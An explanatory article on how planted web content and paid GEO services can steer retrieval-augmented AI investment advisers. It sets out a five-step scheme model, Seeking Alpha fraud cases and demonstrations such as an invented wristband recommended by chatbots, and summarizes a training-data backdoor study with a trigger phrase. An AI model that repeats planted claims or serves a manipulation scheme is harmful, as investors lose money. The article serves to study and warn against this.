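# Manipulating AI investment advisers with planted web content to move asset prices

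## How AI advisers read the web and how stock promoters profit

A promoter can try to manipulate a security's price by publishing false or paid claims about it where AI systems will find them and pass them on to investors. The promoter then trades on any resulting price change. This is possible because many AI assistants now search the web before they answer, so an investor who asks what to buy gets a reply based partly on what other people have put online.

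A retrieval-augmented adviser is an AI assistant that searches the web or a document store and bases its investment advice on what it finds. Planted content is text that someone publishes so that AI systems will retrieve it and favor or criticize a chosen security.

### From a question to an answer

Suppose an investor asks an assistant which small battery makers are worth buying. The assistant's language model learned from text gathered before a certain date, so the assistant searches the web for recent news. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* says that ChatGPT typically rewrites a question into one or more targeted queries when it uses outside search providers. The battery question might become a few keywords plus the current year. If the user has turned on the memory feature, saved facts about them can affect the wording, so two investors who ask the same question may trigger different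 searches.

The search returns a list of pages. The assistant may read only the snippet, a short extract shown with each result, or it may load the full text of the page. ChatGPT may then send narrower queries, perhaps about one company from the first results. The assistant keeps some of this material, and the model writes its answer from the question and the retained text, often with links. OpenAI warns that results and citations can be incomplete, outdated or incorrect, and tells users to open a cited source and check that it supports the answer. An audited annual report and a stranger's forum post both reach the model as text, and the answer may restate either one in the same even tone.

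Computer scientists call the general technique retrieval-augmented generation. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) describes its usual form. A retriever converts the question and the stored documents into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that approximately capture meaning, and gives the model the passages closest to the question. The documents are typically a fixed collection that few people can write to, and one question usually triggers one retrieval. An assistant that searches a bank's own research notes would fit this description. On the open web almost anyone can publish, including a stock promoter, but nobody can guarantee that a search will return a given page.

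A deep-research agent answers a question by running many searches and writing a report with citations. It splits the question into parts, searches on each, selects sources and arranges them in an outline before writing. STORM, an open system, works this way, and OpenAI and Google offer commercial versions. The wording of the searches changes from run to run, and a promoter cannot know it in advance, which should make the agent harder to target. But Zhang and colleagues found that on many topics, including financial guidance, differently worded searches keep returning the same few pages of user-generated content, such as Reddit threads, wikis and forums, which anyone can add to.

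An investor who uses a chat assistant or a deep-research agent still reads the answer and decides whether to trade. A trading agent is an AI system that reads market data and news and places buy or sell orders itself. Some brokers now give these agents access to customers' accounts, so a false claim can lead to an order without any human having read it.

### Poisoning what a model retrieves and poisoning what it learned

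Retrieval poisoning changes a model's answer by altering the documents it retrieves, without changing the model. The effect can begin as soon as a search returns the altered page, and it normally ends when the page disappears from the results. In training-data poisoning, an attacker changes the model itself by getting text into the data a developer uses to train it. The model then carries the effect wherever people use it, whether or not it searches.

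Debates about planted content often confuse poisoning a model's training data with planting pages for it to read while answering, usually by citing one number, 250. The number comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Davies and Gal, 2025), a study by Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained 72 models, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained ordinary prose, then a fixed trigger phrase, then random gibberish. One hundred documents did not reliably work, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger phrase, even though the largest had over 20 times as much training data as the smallest. Researchers had commonly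 assumed that an attacker must control some percentage of the training data, but the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's.

This result is important for understanding training, but it is of little use to a stock promoter. The poisoned models produced gibberish, not share recommendations, when the trigger phrase appeared, and otherwise behaved normally. Anthropic leaves open whether the pattern holds for larger models or more complicated behavior, and says the attacker's main difficulty is getting chosen text into a developer's training data. Text that a developer collects today can also affect only models trained later, while a promoter holding shares wants buyers soon. The figure of 250 does not apply to retrieval, where a single altered page can be enough if the search returns it and the model uses it.

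### Pump-and-dump and short-and-distort

In a pump-and-dump, a promoter buys a security, promotes it with false or misleading claims, and sells to the people who respond. *Avoiding Pump-and-Dump Scams*, from FINRA, which oversees US brokers, divides the scheme into a setup, a pump and a dump. In the setup, the fraudsters quietly buy much of the public float, the shares available for everyday investors to trade. In the pump, they promote the stock by email, social media, text message or encrypted group chat, often promising imminent good news such as a major contract. Once the price climbs, momentum investors may buy because of the climb alone, even if the claims didn't convince them, and some start promoting the stock too. In the dump, the fraudsters sell, sometimes within seconds, and the price collapses. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's investor guide, *Pump and Dump Schemes*,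 adds that promoters often claim to have inside information.

Suppose a promoter buys a million shares at 20 cents each, for $200,000. The promotion lifts the price to 60 cents, but the promoter's own selling pushes it back down, so the shares sell for an average of 45 cents, or $450,000 in total. The $250,000 gain, before the cost of the promotion, comes from the people who bought as the price rose.

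Promoters usually target thinly traded stocks, which have so little daily trading that modest orders move their prices. A promoter can afford to buy a large part of the shares available for public trading, and a small number of other buyers can then push up the price. Many of these stocks trade over the counter rather than on an exchange. The Nebraska Department of Banking and Finance points out that companies traded this way do not have to meet an exchange's listing standards. FINRA has also seen more schemes in recent years involving low-priced stocks on national exchanges.

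FINRA also says promoters target tiny companies because little public information about them is available, and this reason may matter more when the audience includes AI systems. A planted page about a large company competes with filings, analyst coverage and years of news. A tiny company may have only a handful of pages written about it, so a few planted ones could make up most of what a search can find. But few people ask about a company they have never heard of, so the planted content would have to appear in answers to broader questions, like the one about battery makers, where it faces far more competition.

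Short-and-distort is the reverse scheme. The trader bets that a share price will fall, then spreads damaging claims about the company. The bet is typically a short sale, in which the trader borrows shares, sells them and hopes to buy them back for less. In June 2026 a Los Angeles jury convicted Andrew Left, a well-known short seller and television commentator, of securities fraud. The Justice Department's *Activist Short Seller Convicted for $21M Stock Market Manipulation Scheme* describes his method. Left took a position before publishing a view on a company, entered orders in advance to trade against that view, and closed out quickly on the short-term price move. He bet on rises as well as falls, and some of his positions were options that expired on the day of publication or within five days of it. Prosecutors said he made false and misleading statements, but a law firm's note, Fenwick's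 *Criminal Conviction of Activist Short Seller Andrew Left Signals New Era*, stresses that their case did not rest on the reports being untrue and that the jury acquitted him on four counts. The case is therefore better evidence of how such a trader times positions than of how lies move prices.

The reverse scheme can also target larger companies. Mitts (2020), in *Short and Distort*, examined 1,720 attacks that pseudonymous authors published on mid-sized and large companies between 2010 and 2017. Share prices fell and then sharply reversed, which Mitts attributed to manipulative options trading by the authors. He put the total mispricing at more than $20.1 billion. Carson Block, who has an interest in the matter because he runs the short-selling firm Muddy Waters, disputes nearly all of this in *Distorting the Shorts* (2022). He argues that Mitts's own data show investors largely accepting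 the articles as correct, and that the authors' trading did not drive the declines. The extent of the manipulation is therefore disputed, but the study does establish that pseudonymous articles about sizeable companies have come just before large price moves, which is reason to look beyond penny stocks.

### Five steps, all of them necessary

To run either scheme through AI advisers, a promoter needs five things to happen in order.

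1. **Content.** Someone writes the claim and gets it online. Promoters paid for favorable articles long before AI assistants existed, and firms now sell generative engine optimization (GEO), which is writing and placing content so that AI answers cite or repeat it, whether honestly or not.
2. **Retrieval.** The adviser's searches return the planted text. The exposure rate is the share of runs in which this happens and the model receives the text.
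3. **Repetition.** The model uses the claim. The mention rate is the share of answers that name the promoted item, either overall or among exposed runs only.
4. **Orders.** People or trading agents buy or sell because of the answer.
5. **Price.** Those orders move the price far enough, while the promoter still holds the position, to pay for the whole exercise.

A failure at any step sinks the scheme. Partial success at each step also shrinks the total quickly, because the rates multiply. Zhang and colleagues saw no mention of their promoted item in any run where the search had not returned the altered text, so in their data the overall mention rate is simply the exposure rate times the mention rate among exposed runs. The same reasoning extends to the money:

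buying = N × e × m × a × v

Here N is the number of relevant questions that investors ask, e is the exposure rate, m is the mention rate among exposed runs, a is the share of people who buy after reading such an answer, and v is the average order. If investors ask 10,000 questions, the exposure rate is 50%, the mention rate is 40%, 5% of readers buy, and the average order is $500, the result is $50,000 of buying. These numbers are made up, and the three rates are not especially low. That much buying would be negligible for a large company's stock but might matter a good deal for one that hardly trades.

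The formula also helps in interpreting experiments. If a researcher gives the planted text directly to a model, e is 100%, and a high success rate reflects only the third step. With trading agents, the model's output is itself the order, so the value of a can be close to 100%, and v depends on how much money the owner has put under the agent's control.

The formula leaves out time. A traditional promoter can send a million messages in one morning, but an AI adviser answers only when people ask. The same $50,000 could therefore come in over an afternoon or over three months, with very different effects on the price.

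### How many investors ask AI, and how far they trust it

Surveys give some idea of N and a, though their figures vary widely with the question. In June 2026 the polling firm Opinium, working with the Investment Association, the trade body for UK fund managers, surveyed 836 UK investors of all ages. Opinium's *AI and Investing* reports that 54% had used AI for information related to investing, which could be as basic as what a bond is. Only 11% used it for ideas on what to invest in, which is the use a promoter needs. Professional Paraplanner's *One in four retail investors turn to AI to support financial decisions* (2026) reports that 23% of UK retail investors in a survey by the fund company Fidelity International used AI to help inform investment decisions.

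eToro's *Retail investors flock to AI tools* (2025) reports that 19% of 11,000 retail investors in 13 countries used AI tools to pick or alter investments, up from 13% a year earlier. Among 1,000 American investors, the share was 30%, according to eToro's *US Retail Investors Flock to AI Tools* (2025). eToro, a trading platform with a commercial interest in the subject, paid for the research behind these often-quoted figures. Opinium ran the fieldwork in August 2025 among people who held at least one investment product, whether or not they were eToro customers. Neither release limits "AI tools" to assistants that search the web, so the share of investors exposed to retrieval poisoning may be smaller.

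On 24 July 2026, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) surveyed 666 people aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or would consider buying some within a year. The FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities* reports that 56% trusted AI tools, compared with 46% for the press and 29% for social media influencers. The survey also found that 44% wrongly believed that AI-generated financial information is regulated. Another question found that 38% thought it fine to make an investment decision solely on AI output, though this doesn't show how many had done so.

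Yet 86% of the same sample understood the need to check an AI tool's sources. If both percentages cover all 666 people, at least 24% held both views. Checking may also help less than it seems, because a reader who follows a link to planted content finds a page that fully supports the AI's answer.

Surveys that include older people and the wider public find less trust in AI advice. Among Opinium's investors of all ages, 45% trusted AI chatbots for investment guidance and 49% did not, while 68% of those aged 18 to 34 trusted them. In the United States, Gallup and the financial firm Edward Jones polled 5,075 adults in the spring of 2026. About three in ten had at least some confidence in AI's expertise on money, and 3% had a great deal (Morga, 2026, *20% of Americans are already using AI for financial advice*). Of those who had sought financial guidance in the past year, 18% had used AI and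 73% had done their own internet research (Kemp, *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance*).

People may not act on advice in the way their poll answers about trust suggest. The Ontario Securities Commission tested behavior in a simulated investing exercise and found no material difference in how closely participants followed suggestions from a human and from an AI system (*Artificial Intelligence and Retail Investing*). The best figure for actual purchases comes from Verasight's *Three-quarters of Americans haven't used AI to manage money or investments* (2026), a March poll of 1,000 US adults. In it, 11% had researched investment options with AI and about 5% had made an investment based on it. That 5% includes anyone who had done so even once, in any security, so it is not an estimate of a, the share of readers who would buy an unfamiliar stock after a single answer.

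## Paid articles, hoaxes and stock prices before AI advisers

Before investors could ask a chatbot what to buy, promoters reached them through websites that publish stock analysis by outside contributors. The best known is Seeking Alpha, where authors may use pseudonyms and most readers are retail investors (people who invest their own money). The site had over nine million visitors a month in 2014, according to *Fake News* (Kogan, Moskowitz and Niessner, 2019).

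Those readers, like a retrieval-augmented adviser now, had no reliable way to tell who had paid for a confident article by a stranger. Investigators later identified many of the paid articles, so economists could measure trading and prices after each one appeared.

### How companies hid the payments

In April 2017 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) charged 27 firms and people over paid stock articles. Those charged included three public companies, seven promotion or communications firms and nine writers, according to the SEC's *Payments for Bullish Articles on Stocks Must Be Disclosed to Investors* (2017). A company hired a promotion firm, the firm hired writers, and the writers posted favorable articles as if nobody had paid them. US law allows paid articles about a stock only if the writer discloses the payment. The SEC alleged that in more than 250 articles the writer falsely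 denied being paid by the company. One writer used at least nine pseudonyms, including one for an invented fund manager with almost 20 years of experience.

The SEC's *In the Matter of Michael A. McCarthy, The DreamTeam Group, LLC* (2017) describes one promotion firm's methods. DreamTeam paid for 39 articles about 13 client companies between August 2012 and February 2014, at $300 each in the SEC's examples. Seeking Alpha had banned paid articles in June 2012, and DreamTeam responded by claiming that it paid writers only for research and that they decided for themselves whether to publish. In fact, it paid only writers who had at least submitted an article.

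When one of DreamTeam's writers suggested a different website, with more readers interested in small companies, DreamTeam replied that it and its clients really wanted Seeking Alpha. DreamTeam also ran a blog on the site, where it posted summaries of the articles it had commissioned as though the companies were attracting interest on their own. In January 2014 Seeking Alpha noticed a pattern in the coverage of DreamTeam's clients and asked about it. DreamTeam denied paying contributors but afterwards paid for another article.

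In 2017, the SEC objected to the hidden payment for such articles. The law firm Shearman & Sterling's summary, *SEC Files Enforcement Actions Against Multiple Defendants In “Trolling-Type” Scheme* (2017), notes that the SEC did not allege any misstatements about the companies themselves. An investor who checked every fact in one of these articles might have found no errors.

### Galena Biopharma, from contract to collapse

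Galena Biopharma was a Nasdaq-listed drug company that had one product, a form of the painkiller fentanyl, and was developing a breast cancer treatment. It was small, but analysts at several brokerages followed it. Kogan and colleagues put its market value at about $350 million in July 2013.

The SEC's *In the Matter of Galena Biopharma, Inc. and Mark J. Ahn* (2017) describes how Galena paid promoters for articles about itself. In January 2012 Ahn, the chief executive, hired a promotion firm called Lidingo to "help generate independent research coverage" for $20,000 a month. He hired a second firm, DreamTeam, in July 2013. Galena paid the two firms at least $530,000 in cash. Lidingo and its writers produced more than 90 articles about the company. None of them disclosed Galena's money, and in more than 40 the writer denied receiving any. Ahn suggested ideas for some articles and reviewed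 some before publication.

Both sides openly discussed the share price. On 29 July 2013, when the stock closed at $1.78, Ahn proposed paying Lidingo for three months, and for nine more if the price passed $3. The contract they signed also gave Lidingo options to buy 250,000 shares. Lidingo told Ahn that its costs exceeded its fees and that it made its money from the shares. It exercised the options in five batches and sold the shares from each batch within a week.

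In September 2013 Galena sold new shares to the public. On the day it announced the sale, Ahn sent Lidingo a list of messages to spread and wrote, "Please own the boards!", referring to online stock message boards. Lidingo passed the list to one of its paid writers.

The best account of what followed is Judge Michael Simon's summary of the shareholders' allegations in *In re Galena Biopharma, Inc. Securities Litigation*. He had to accept them as true at that stage of the lawsuit. The share sale raised $37.8 million for the company. The price kept rising, and Galena's insiders began to sell within a day of its January peak. Over 18 trading days, six officers and directors sold all or nearly all of their shares, and a seventh sold about a fifth. Together they received more than $16 million, of which about $3.8 million went to Ahn.

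| Date | Event | Share price |
|---|---|---|
| 29 July 2013 | Ahn proposes new terms to Lidingo | $1.78 |
| 16 January 2014 | Peak, the day before insiders start selling | $7.48 |
| 31 January 2014 | News of the insider sales has spread | $5.27 |
| Early February 2014 | A Seeking Alpha article reveals payments to a DreamTeam brand | $4.22 |
| 14 February 2014 | Galena admits paying DreamTeam | $3.73 |
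| 17 March 2014 | Galena discloses an SEC investigation | $2.82 |

The price later returned to about $2. It had already fallen almost 30% before anyone published evidence of the paid articles, because investors could see that the people running the company were selling shares. Richard Pearson, a Seeking Alpha contributor who had gone undercover as a DreamTeam writer, published the fullest exposé in March.

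Shareholders filed the October 2014 lawsuit that Kogan and colleagues attribute to the SEC. The SEC was investigating in 2014 and brought its own charges in April 2017. Galena and Ahn settled without admitting or denying the findings. Galena paid a $200,000 penalty. Ahn paid a $600,000 penalty and gave up $677,250 plus interest, and the SEC barred him from running a public company for five years.

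It is unclear how much of the rise the articles caused. The shareholders pointed to seven articles that came out on days when the stock gained between 7% and 15%, with no other news specific to Galena. But they chose those seven from a campaign of more than 100 publications, so we can't infer a typical article's effect from those gains. Galena was also about to launch its painkiller when the promotion picked up in the summer of 2013, which gave investors another reason to buy.

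### Trading and prices after 171 paid articles

Kogan and colleagues collected 171 paid articles by 20 authors about 47 companies. Of these articles, 111 came from Pearson and the rest from the SEC's investigation. They compared them with 334 articles that the same authors had apparently written without payment from a promoter, which reduces the risk of mistaking an author's popularity or style for an effect of the promotion.

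They call the paid articles fake, meaning that the writers intended to deceive. Some of the content was false. A 2013 article praised a drug-delivery technology at a company called Biozone, and the SEC later alleged that work on the technology had stopped the year before. Other articles, including Galena's, may have been largely accurate about the company while hiding who had paid for them.

The first outcome was trading volume. For each stock, the researchers divided a day's volume by the average daily volume between roughly 20 and 140 trading days earlier. They added up these ratios for the day of publication and the next two days, and adjusted for recent company filings, press releases and the previous day's trading.

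On this measure, an article of any kind was associated with a 37% increase in trading. A paid article was associated with a further increase of more than 50% over an unpaid one. This extra trading was concentrated in companies smaller than 90% of those on the New York Stock Exchange, and it was greater where retail investors owned more of the stock. The largest firms showed no significant effect.

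Percentage changes can overstate effects in stocks that hardly trade. The SEC alleged that Biozone's volume went from about 1,100 shares the day before the article to over 4.5 million two days later. When the researchers capped the most extreme observations, the effect of articles in general on the smallest companies dropped from 81% to 54%, which is still large.

More trading doesn't always change a price, so the researchers measured prices separately. Over the same three days, price swings that similar stocks did not share were about 40% larger after a paid article than after an unpaid one. The researchers then followed each stock for a year and subtracted the return on a group of comparable stocks. The smallest companies gained an average of 8% over six months, then lost all of it and ended the year 2.5% down. The paper later reports larger moves, with small companies gaining as much as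 13% relative to unpaid articles by about day 60 and finishing 5% down.

The paid sample includes no large companies, so it provides no evidence about how such articles affect large stocks. The stock prices of mid-sized companies in the sample began to fall as soon as the article came out. To cover large companies, the researchers used software to identify probably deceptive articles among about 350,000 on Seeking Alpha and its rival Motley Fool. Small companies' stock prices again rose, by about 5% over six months, and then fell back. The researchers found no price effect for large companies.

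The 171 articles probably overstate the effect of an ordinary promotion, because regulators tend to pursue the schemes that moved prices most. The articles were also part of wider campaigns. The companies were more likely than usual to issue press releases and regulatory filings in the same week, and their insiders traded in ways that would profit from the rise, so the 8% is better read as the effect of a whole campaign than of an article alone. Some of the later fall may also reflect real trouble, since companies with fake articles tended to report worsening earnings.

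Readers did not recognize the articles as deceptive. Commenters used the words "fake" and "fraud" no more often under paid articles than under unpaid ones, and they were less likely to call a paid article wrong.

After the Galena scandal broke in early 2014, readers became more suspicious of everything on these sites, because they knew some articles were fraudulent but could not tell which. The published version of *Social Media and Financial News Manipulation* (Kogan, Moskowitz and Niessner, 2023) reports that trading volume for small firms declined by 23.5% after investors learned of the fraud. Trading in response to legitimate articles also fell. The 2019 draft shows the same decline for articles on Motley Fool, which was not involved in the scandal, but not for stories in the *Wall Street Journal* or the *New York Times*. Commenters also began using the words "fake" and "fraud" more often.

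### A study that found a smaller reaction

Clarke, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Fake News, Investor Attention, and Market Reaction*, also studied Seeking Alpha, using articles from the SEC's 2017 crackdown. Their findings about readers agree with those of Kogan and colleagues. Fake articles attracted significantly more attention than a control group of legitimate articles, and the study found no sign that commenters could identify the fakes. Seeking Alpha's own editors had only modest success at identifying them.

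The two studies disagree about how investors reacted. Clarke and colleagues found that trading volume and prices reacted less to fake articles than to legitimate ones, though volume still rose. They conclude that the market seems to price fake news correctly. *Does Fake News Move the Stock Market* (Advisor Perspectives, 2018), an early report on their work, went further, claiming that investors had been smart enough to disregard the articles. But the market did react, and even a smaller reaction may be enough for a promoter with a large shareholding to profit.

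The studies may disagree about prices partly because they tracked them for different lengths of time. Kogan and colleagues found gains that built up over two to six months, and a test of the response around publication would miss most of them. The mix of companies also matters, because an effect confined to the smallest firms shrinks when a study averages them with larger ones. Kogan and colleagues saw prices fall for the larger firms in their sample.

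Neither point explains the conflict over volume, because Kogan and colleagues measured volume over only three days and still found a bigger response to fake articles. The difference in comparison groups may explain it. Kogan and colleagues compared paid articles with others by the same authors, who took promoters' money and may not have had much influence otherwise. A broader group of legitimate articles would include work by respected authors and pieces that accompany real news, both of which can prompt heavy trading. Paid articles could therefore prompt more trading than their authors' other work but less than the broader group.

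If that is right, the studies' findings are more consistent than they seem. Paid articles drew readers and some extra trading, and where prices rose, they rose slowly and in very small companies. The evidence for the price rise is weaker than the evidence for the readers and trading, since it depends largely on one research team and on cases that regulators had selected.

### Attacks on larger companies

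Mitts studied pseudonymous attacks on companies, drawn from 2,900 critical articles on Seeking Alpha. He matched them with comparable attacks published under real names and found that sharp price recoveries followed the pseudonymous attacks rather than the named ones. Block disputes his conclusions.

Mitts's main evidence of manipulation comes from options. A put option gains value when a stock falls, and a call option gains when it rises. When a pseudonymous attack appeared, trading in puts on the target company increased relative to calls. From the second to the fifth day afterward, the pattern reversed and trading in calls increased. Some of the put buying came the day before publication, when few people besides the author, anyone the author had told and perhaps the site's editors could have known about the article. Mitts acknowledges that he cannot prove the authors made the trades.

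One of Mitts's examples is Insulet, which makes insulin pumps. On 29 November 2016, an author called SkyTides published an article about alleged bribery of doctors and a payoff to a whistleblower. The stock fell about 7% within two days, from $35.21 to $32.77, but by 5 December it was above its starting price. Somebody had bought a large number of put options the day before the article appeared and sold them afterward. Mitts found no obvious false statement in the article, because its author wrote narrowly about "allegations" and "evidence", and it may well be true that someone made an allegation even if the allegation is false.

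Mitts also argues that investors keep listening because they give some credence to a new pseudonym with no record of lying. After a few misleading attacks, the author can drop the name and start again under another, which someone writing under a real name can't easily do.

Mitts's results differ from those of Kogan and colleagues, who found price effects only in very small companies. But Mitts studied attacks rather than praise, and the sharpest moves he found lasted only days. Larger companies also have active options markets, which let a trader profit from a small, brief fall, while many of the tiny companies that promoters favor have no options.

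The fall was much larger in the Farmland Partners case. In 2018 an author using the name Rota Fortunae claimed on Seeking Alpha that 310% of the company's 2017 earnings might be invented and that it risked insolvency. The company, which owns farmland, called the claims false and misleading. *The Role of Accounting Information in an Era of Fake News* (Liu and Moss, 2022) reports that its shares still fell by about 40%, and the University of Colorado Boulder (2025) says the whole drop happened in one day. Farmland Partners sued the author and others who had bet against the stock before the article was published. Liu and Moss report that it won after three years, and that the author stayed anonymous for nearly two of them.

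Writers of deceptive articles may also time them for moments when readers have little to check them against. Liu and Moss applied the same kind of text analysis as Kogan and colleagues to more than 125,000 articles. Articles that were probably fake peaked the day before a company announced its earnings and dropped sharply once the figures were out, while other articles peaked the day after the announcement. They also found that companies that published more forecasts and more readable annual reports had fewer fake articles written about them, and that reactions to those articles were mostly weaker.

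### Hoaxes that last minutes

A false report can also move a whole stock market for a few minutes. On 23 April 2013 hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. US share indexes fell by about 1% in a couple of minutes. They recovered within minutes, after the news agency and the White House said the report was false.

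A fake takeover story had a similar effect on Twitter's stock in July 2015, when a website imitating Bloomberg News reported a $31 billion bid for the company. SUNY Poly's *Paper on financial ‘Fake News’ the Most Downloaded* (2018) describes a study of the episode by the finance researchers Brigada and Pratt. The stock jumped nearly 8%, and several media outlets repeated the news. Within five minutes, a CNBC journalist who had shared the story told viewers that the site was a hoax, and the price reversed. Option prices reacted later than the stock did.

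Both hoaxes ended quickly because somebody with authority could check one simple fact. The claims about Galena were mostly opinions and forecasts about its drugs, which nobody could quickly disprove. Farmland denied the claims against it, but investors had reason to discount a denial from the accused company, and checking its accounts would take time. A promoter who needs months to sell shares therefore does better with a debatable forecast than with a shocking lie, but a trader who has bought options in advance might need only the few minutes that a hoax lasts.

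### What changes when the reader is an AI system

An AI adviser could check the Galena articles' statements about drugs and sales against the company's own filings and find little to correct, because the missing information was who had paid for the articles. The shareholders alleged that one person wrote two of the articles under the pen names "Wonderful Wizard" and "Kingmaker". If so, an adviser that cited both could present one paid writer as two independent supporters.

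The advantage of promoting small companies should carry over to AI advisers, but the advantage of being popular with readers may not. Fake articles succeeded partly because people clicked on them, perhaps attracted by dramatic claims. A headline that attracts people may not make an AI adviser any more likely to retrieve the page. An adviser that reads several pages may also find the rebuttal. The article that exposed Galena's payments appeared on Seeking Alpha itself, but someone who had read only the favorable pieces there could easily have missed it.

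Exposing a fraud would also have different effects if investors relied on AI advisers. After the Galena scandal, each investor could decide to stop trusting Seeking Alpha, and many seem to have done so. People who get their information from an AI answer may not notice which site it came from, so the AI's developer would have to lower the site's rank or exclude it. That could protect every user at once, but if the developer did nothing, users might keep relying on a source they would have rejected themselves.

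Seeking Alpha's readers saw a new article at roughly the same time, which helps explain why trading rose within three days. With AI advisers, the speed of the reaction depends on the kind of system. A five-minute hoax would usually be over before most chat assistant users asked about it, but a trading agent that monitors the news could place an order within those five minutes.

The measured price changes cannot be applied directly to AI advice. The 8% gain was in stocks listed on US exchanges and came from campaigns that combined articles with press releases and insider trading. Kogan and colleagues left out the over-the-counter companies in the SEC's cases because their price database did not cover them. The effect on those stocks could be larger.

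## Producing and placing content for AI answers

DreamTeam had to find and pay a writer for every article. A promoter can now have software write a dozen articles in one sitting, and companies openly charge to get such articles into AI answers. It is much less clear how well these services work, or whether anyone has used them to move a share price.

### What GEO companies sell

Some GEO is honest. In *GEO Experiment*, the marketing agency Seer Interactive noticed that AI answers kept saying it had high turnover among account managers. The claim came from one 2018 review that several business directories had copied, so a single complaint looked like agreement among independent sources. Seer published its actual staff retention rate, 79.2%, and the AI search engine Perplexity cited the figure the same day. But Perplexity later changed which sources it used, and by February the citations had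 disappeared.

Other companies publish a list of the best products in their field and put their own first. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, BBC journalist Thomas Germain recalls a study in which ChatGPT cited such a list in about 44% of cases when asked for the best of something. These lists may contain no false statements, but the companies have an interest in the ranking, and a reader of the AI's answer may never learn who wrote the list.

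*GEO“口碑”两极 AI搜索遭遇信任危机* (2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper 浙江法治报, distinguishes "white-hat" from "black-hat" GEO and reports that some GEO workers forge authoritative reports and invent experts for AI systems to cite.

The most detailed public information about the trade comes from China, where vendors advertise on ordinary shopping sites. Jiemian News' *In China, a new market is emerging to engineer AI's answers* cites an estimate that the Chinese market grew 215% in the year to the second quarter of 2025. In early 2026, the share prices of some leading Chinese companies linked to GEO nearly doubled in a month because of investor enthusiasm for it.

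One vendor told China's state broadcaster, CCTV, that his firm had served more than 200 clients in a year and could put a client in the top three on any AI platform. CCTV's account, which appears in Huanqiu's *3·15晚会曝光!有人向AI“投毒”,你搜索的答案可能是广告*, also quotes him as saying that the platforms change their algorithms every week, so clients need a constant supply of new articles. He has a commercial interest in saying this, but it fits Seer's experience, and KrASIA's *GEO or gimmick?* also describes volatile results.

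### An invented champion and an invented wristband

In February 2026 Germain spent 20 minutes writing an article for his personal website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. He put himself first, citing a championship that doesn't exist. Less than 24 hours later, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and the AI summaries above Google's search results all repeated the ranking when he asked about it. Anthropic's Claude did not. Some answers noted that the article might be a joke. After Germain edited it to deny this, the chatbots seemed to treat it more seriously for a while.

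The security writer Bruce Schneier quoted Germain's account in *Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier, 2026). That title is misleading because the chatbots were almost certainly retrieving the page, not training on it. Developers could hardly have retrained several models overnight.

Germain had chosen an easy target because, as Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out, Google's data showed essentially no searches for the topic, so his page had little competition. When Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, published an article naming herself champion, the chatbot she was trying to influence still named Germain. He suspects that other coverage helped him, including his own BBC article, which repeated the false claim to expose it. If he is right, debunking a planted claim can sometimes help it survive.

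CCTV's demonstration, broadcast in March 2026, included a harder test. An industry insider bought a program called the Liqing GEO Optimization System from an online shop and used it to promote the Apollo-9, a health wristband he had made up. The program wrote more than ten articles with invented customer feedback, fake ratings and absurd specifications such as "quantum entanglement sensing". It then posted two of them to accounts the insider had prepared.

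Two hours later he asked an AI model about the Apollo-9 by name. The model's answer repeated the specifications and described the wristband as suitable for middle-aged and elderly users and people interested in health. It relied on one of the articles posted that morning. The insider then published 11 articles over three days, mostly fake expert reviews, and asked AI models to recommend a health wristband, without naming a product. Two models recommended the Apollo-9 and ranked it near the top.

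The second question is closer to what a stock promoter needs, because a general request for a wristband also returns real products with real reviews.

CCTV did not name the models it tested, say how many it tested, or report how often each one recommended the wristband. It also had reason to want a striking result. The China Media Project, which studies Chinese media, explains that CCTV had the demonstration staged for its annual consumer-rights broadcast, when Chinese state media were already campaigning against "AI poisoning". Accounts of the timing also differ. *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning* (Cheng, 2026) reports that two models recommended the product within hours rather than after three days.

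Cheng also reports that ByteDance said such systems had not affected its chatbot, Doubao, and that Alibaba said they had not affected the core reasoning ability of its Qwen model. Alibaba's statement does not rule out false pages reaching Qwen's answers through a web search.

Two other tests gave similar results. Before the CCTV broadcast, a Chinese reporter made up a smart cup whose name sounds like the Chinese for "all fake". Within hours, several mainstream AI systems recommended it and gave false shop prices. The marketing agency Fractl placed a made-up company alongside five real competitors in simulated search results. Six of the nine models it tested recommended the made-up company in 94% to 100% of runs, according to ConsumerAffairs (2026). Because Fractl supplied the search results itself, its test did not measure how often a real search would find such a company.

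None of these tests involved a security. An AI adviser might catch an invented product by noticing that no manufacturer or reputable shop lists it. A stock promoter would normally make false claims about a real company with a real ticker symbol and real filings, so checking that the company exists would not expose the false claims. But the adviser could compare them with the company's filings, and it had nothing similar to check for the Apollo-9.

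### Listed companies before their earnings

Germain found that some AI answers about personal finance drew on sponsored or self-promotional content, and he mentions that questions about retirement accounts are a target of manipulation. The most specific report about shares appeared in the Chinese business publication Caixin in August 2026. According to Caixin Global's AI-generated summary, an executive at a leading GEO company described meetings before earnings releases at which listed companies, their public relations firms and GEO vendors decide what AI systems should tell investors.

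The vendors work out what investors are likely to ask and how AI systems currently answer. They write content that supports the client's preferred account and spread it across sites that AI systems read. Clients also use the service to suppress negative coverage or to plant damaging information about competitors. Such damaging information could supply the false claims for a short-and-distort scheme.

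The price is low compared with what promoters charged for human writers.

| Service | Price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One article by a DreamTeam writer, 2012–14 | $300 | SEC |
| Galena's first contract with Lidingo, 2012 | $20,000 a month | SEC |
| Posting one article on a Chinese website | Tens of yuan (under $15) | Huanqiu |
| Three-month GEO subscription in China | 3,600 to 32,800 yuan ($520 to $4,765) | China Media Project |
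| A mention in answers from DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot | Several thousand to over 10,000 yuan (over $1,400) | KrASIA |
| GEO for a listed company | About 50,000 yuan a quarter (roughly $7,000) | Caixin Global |

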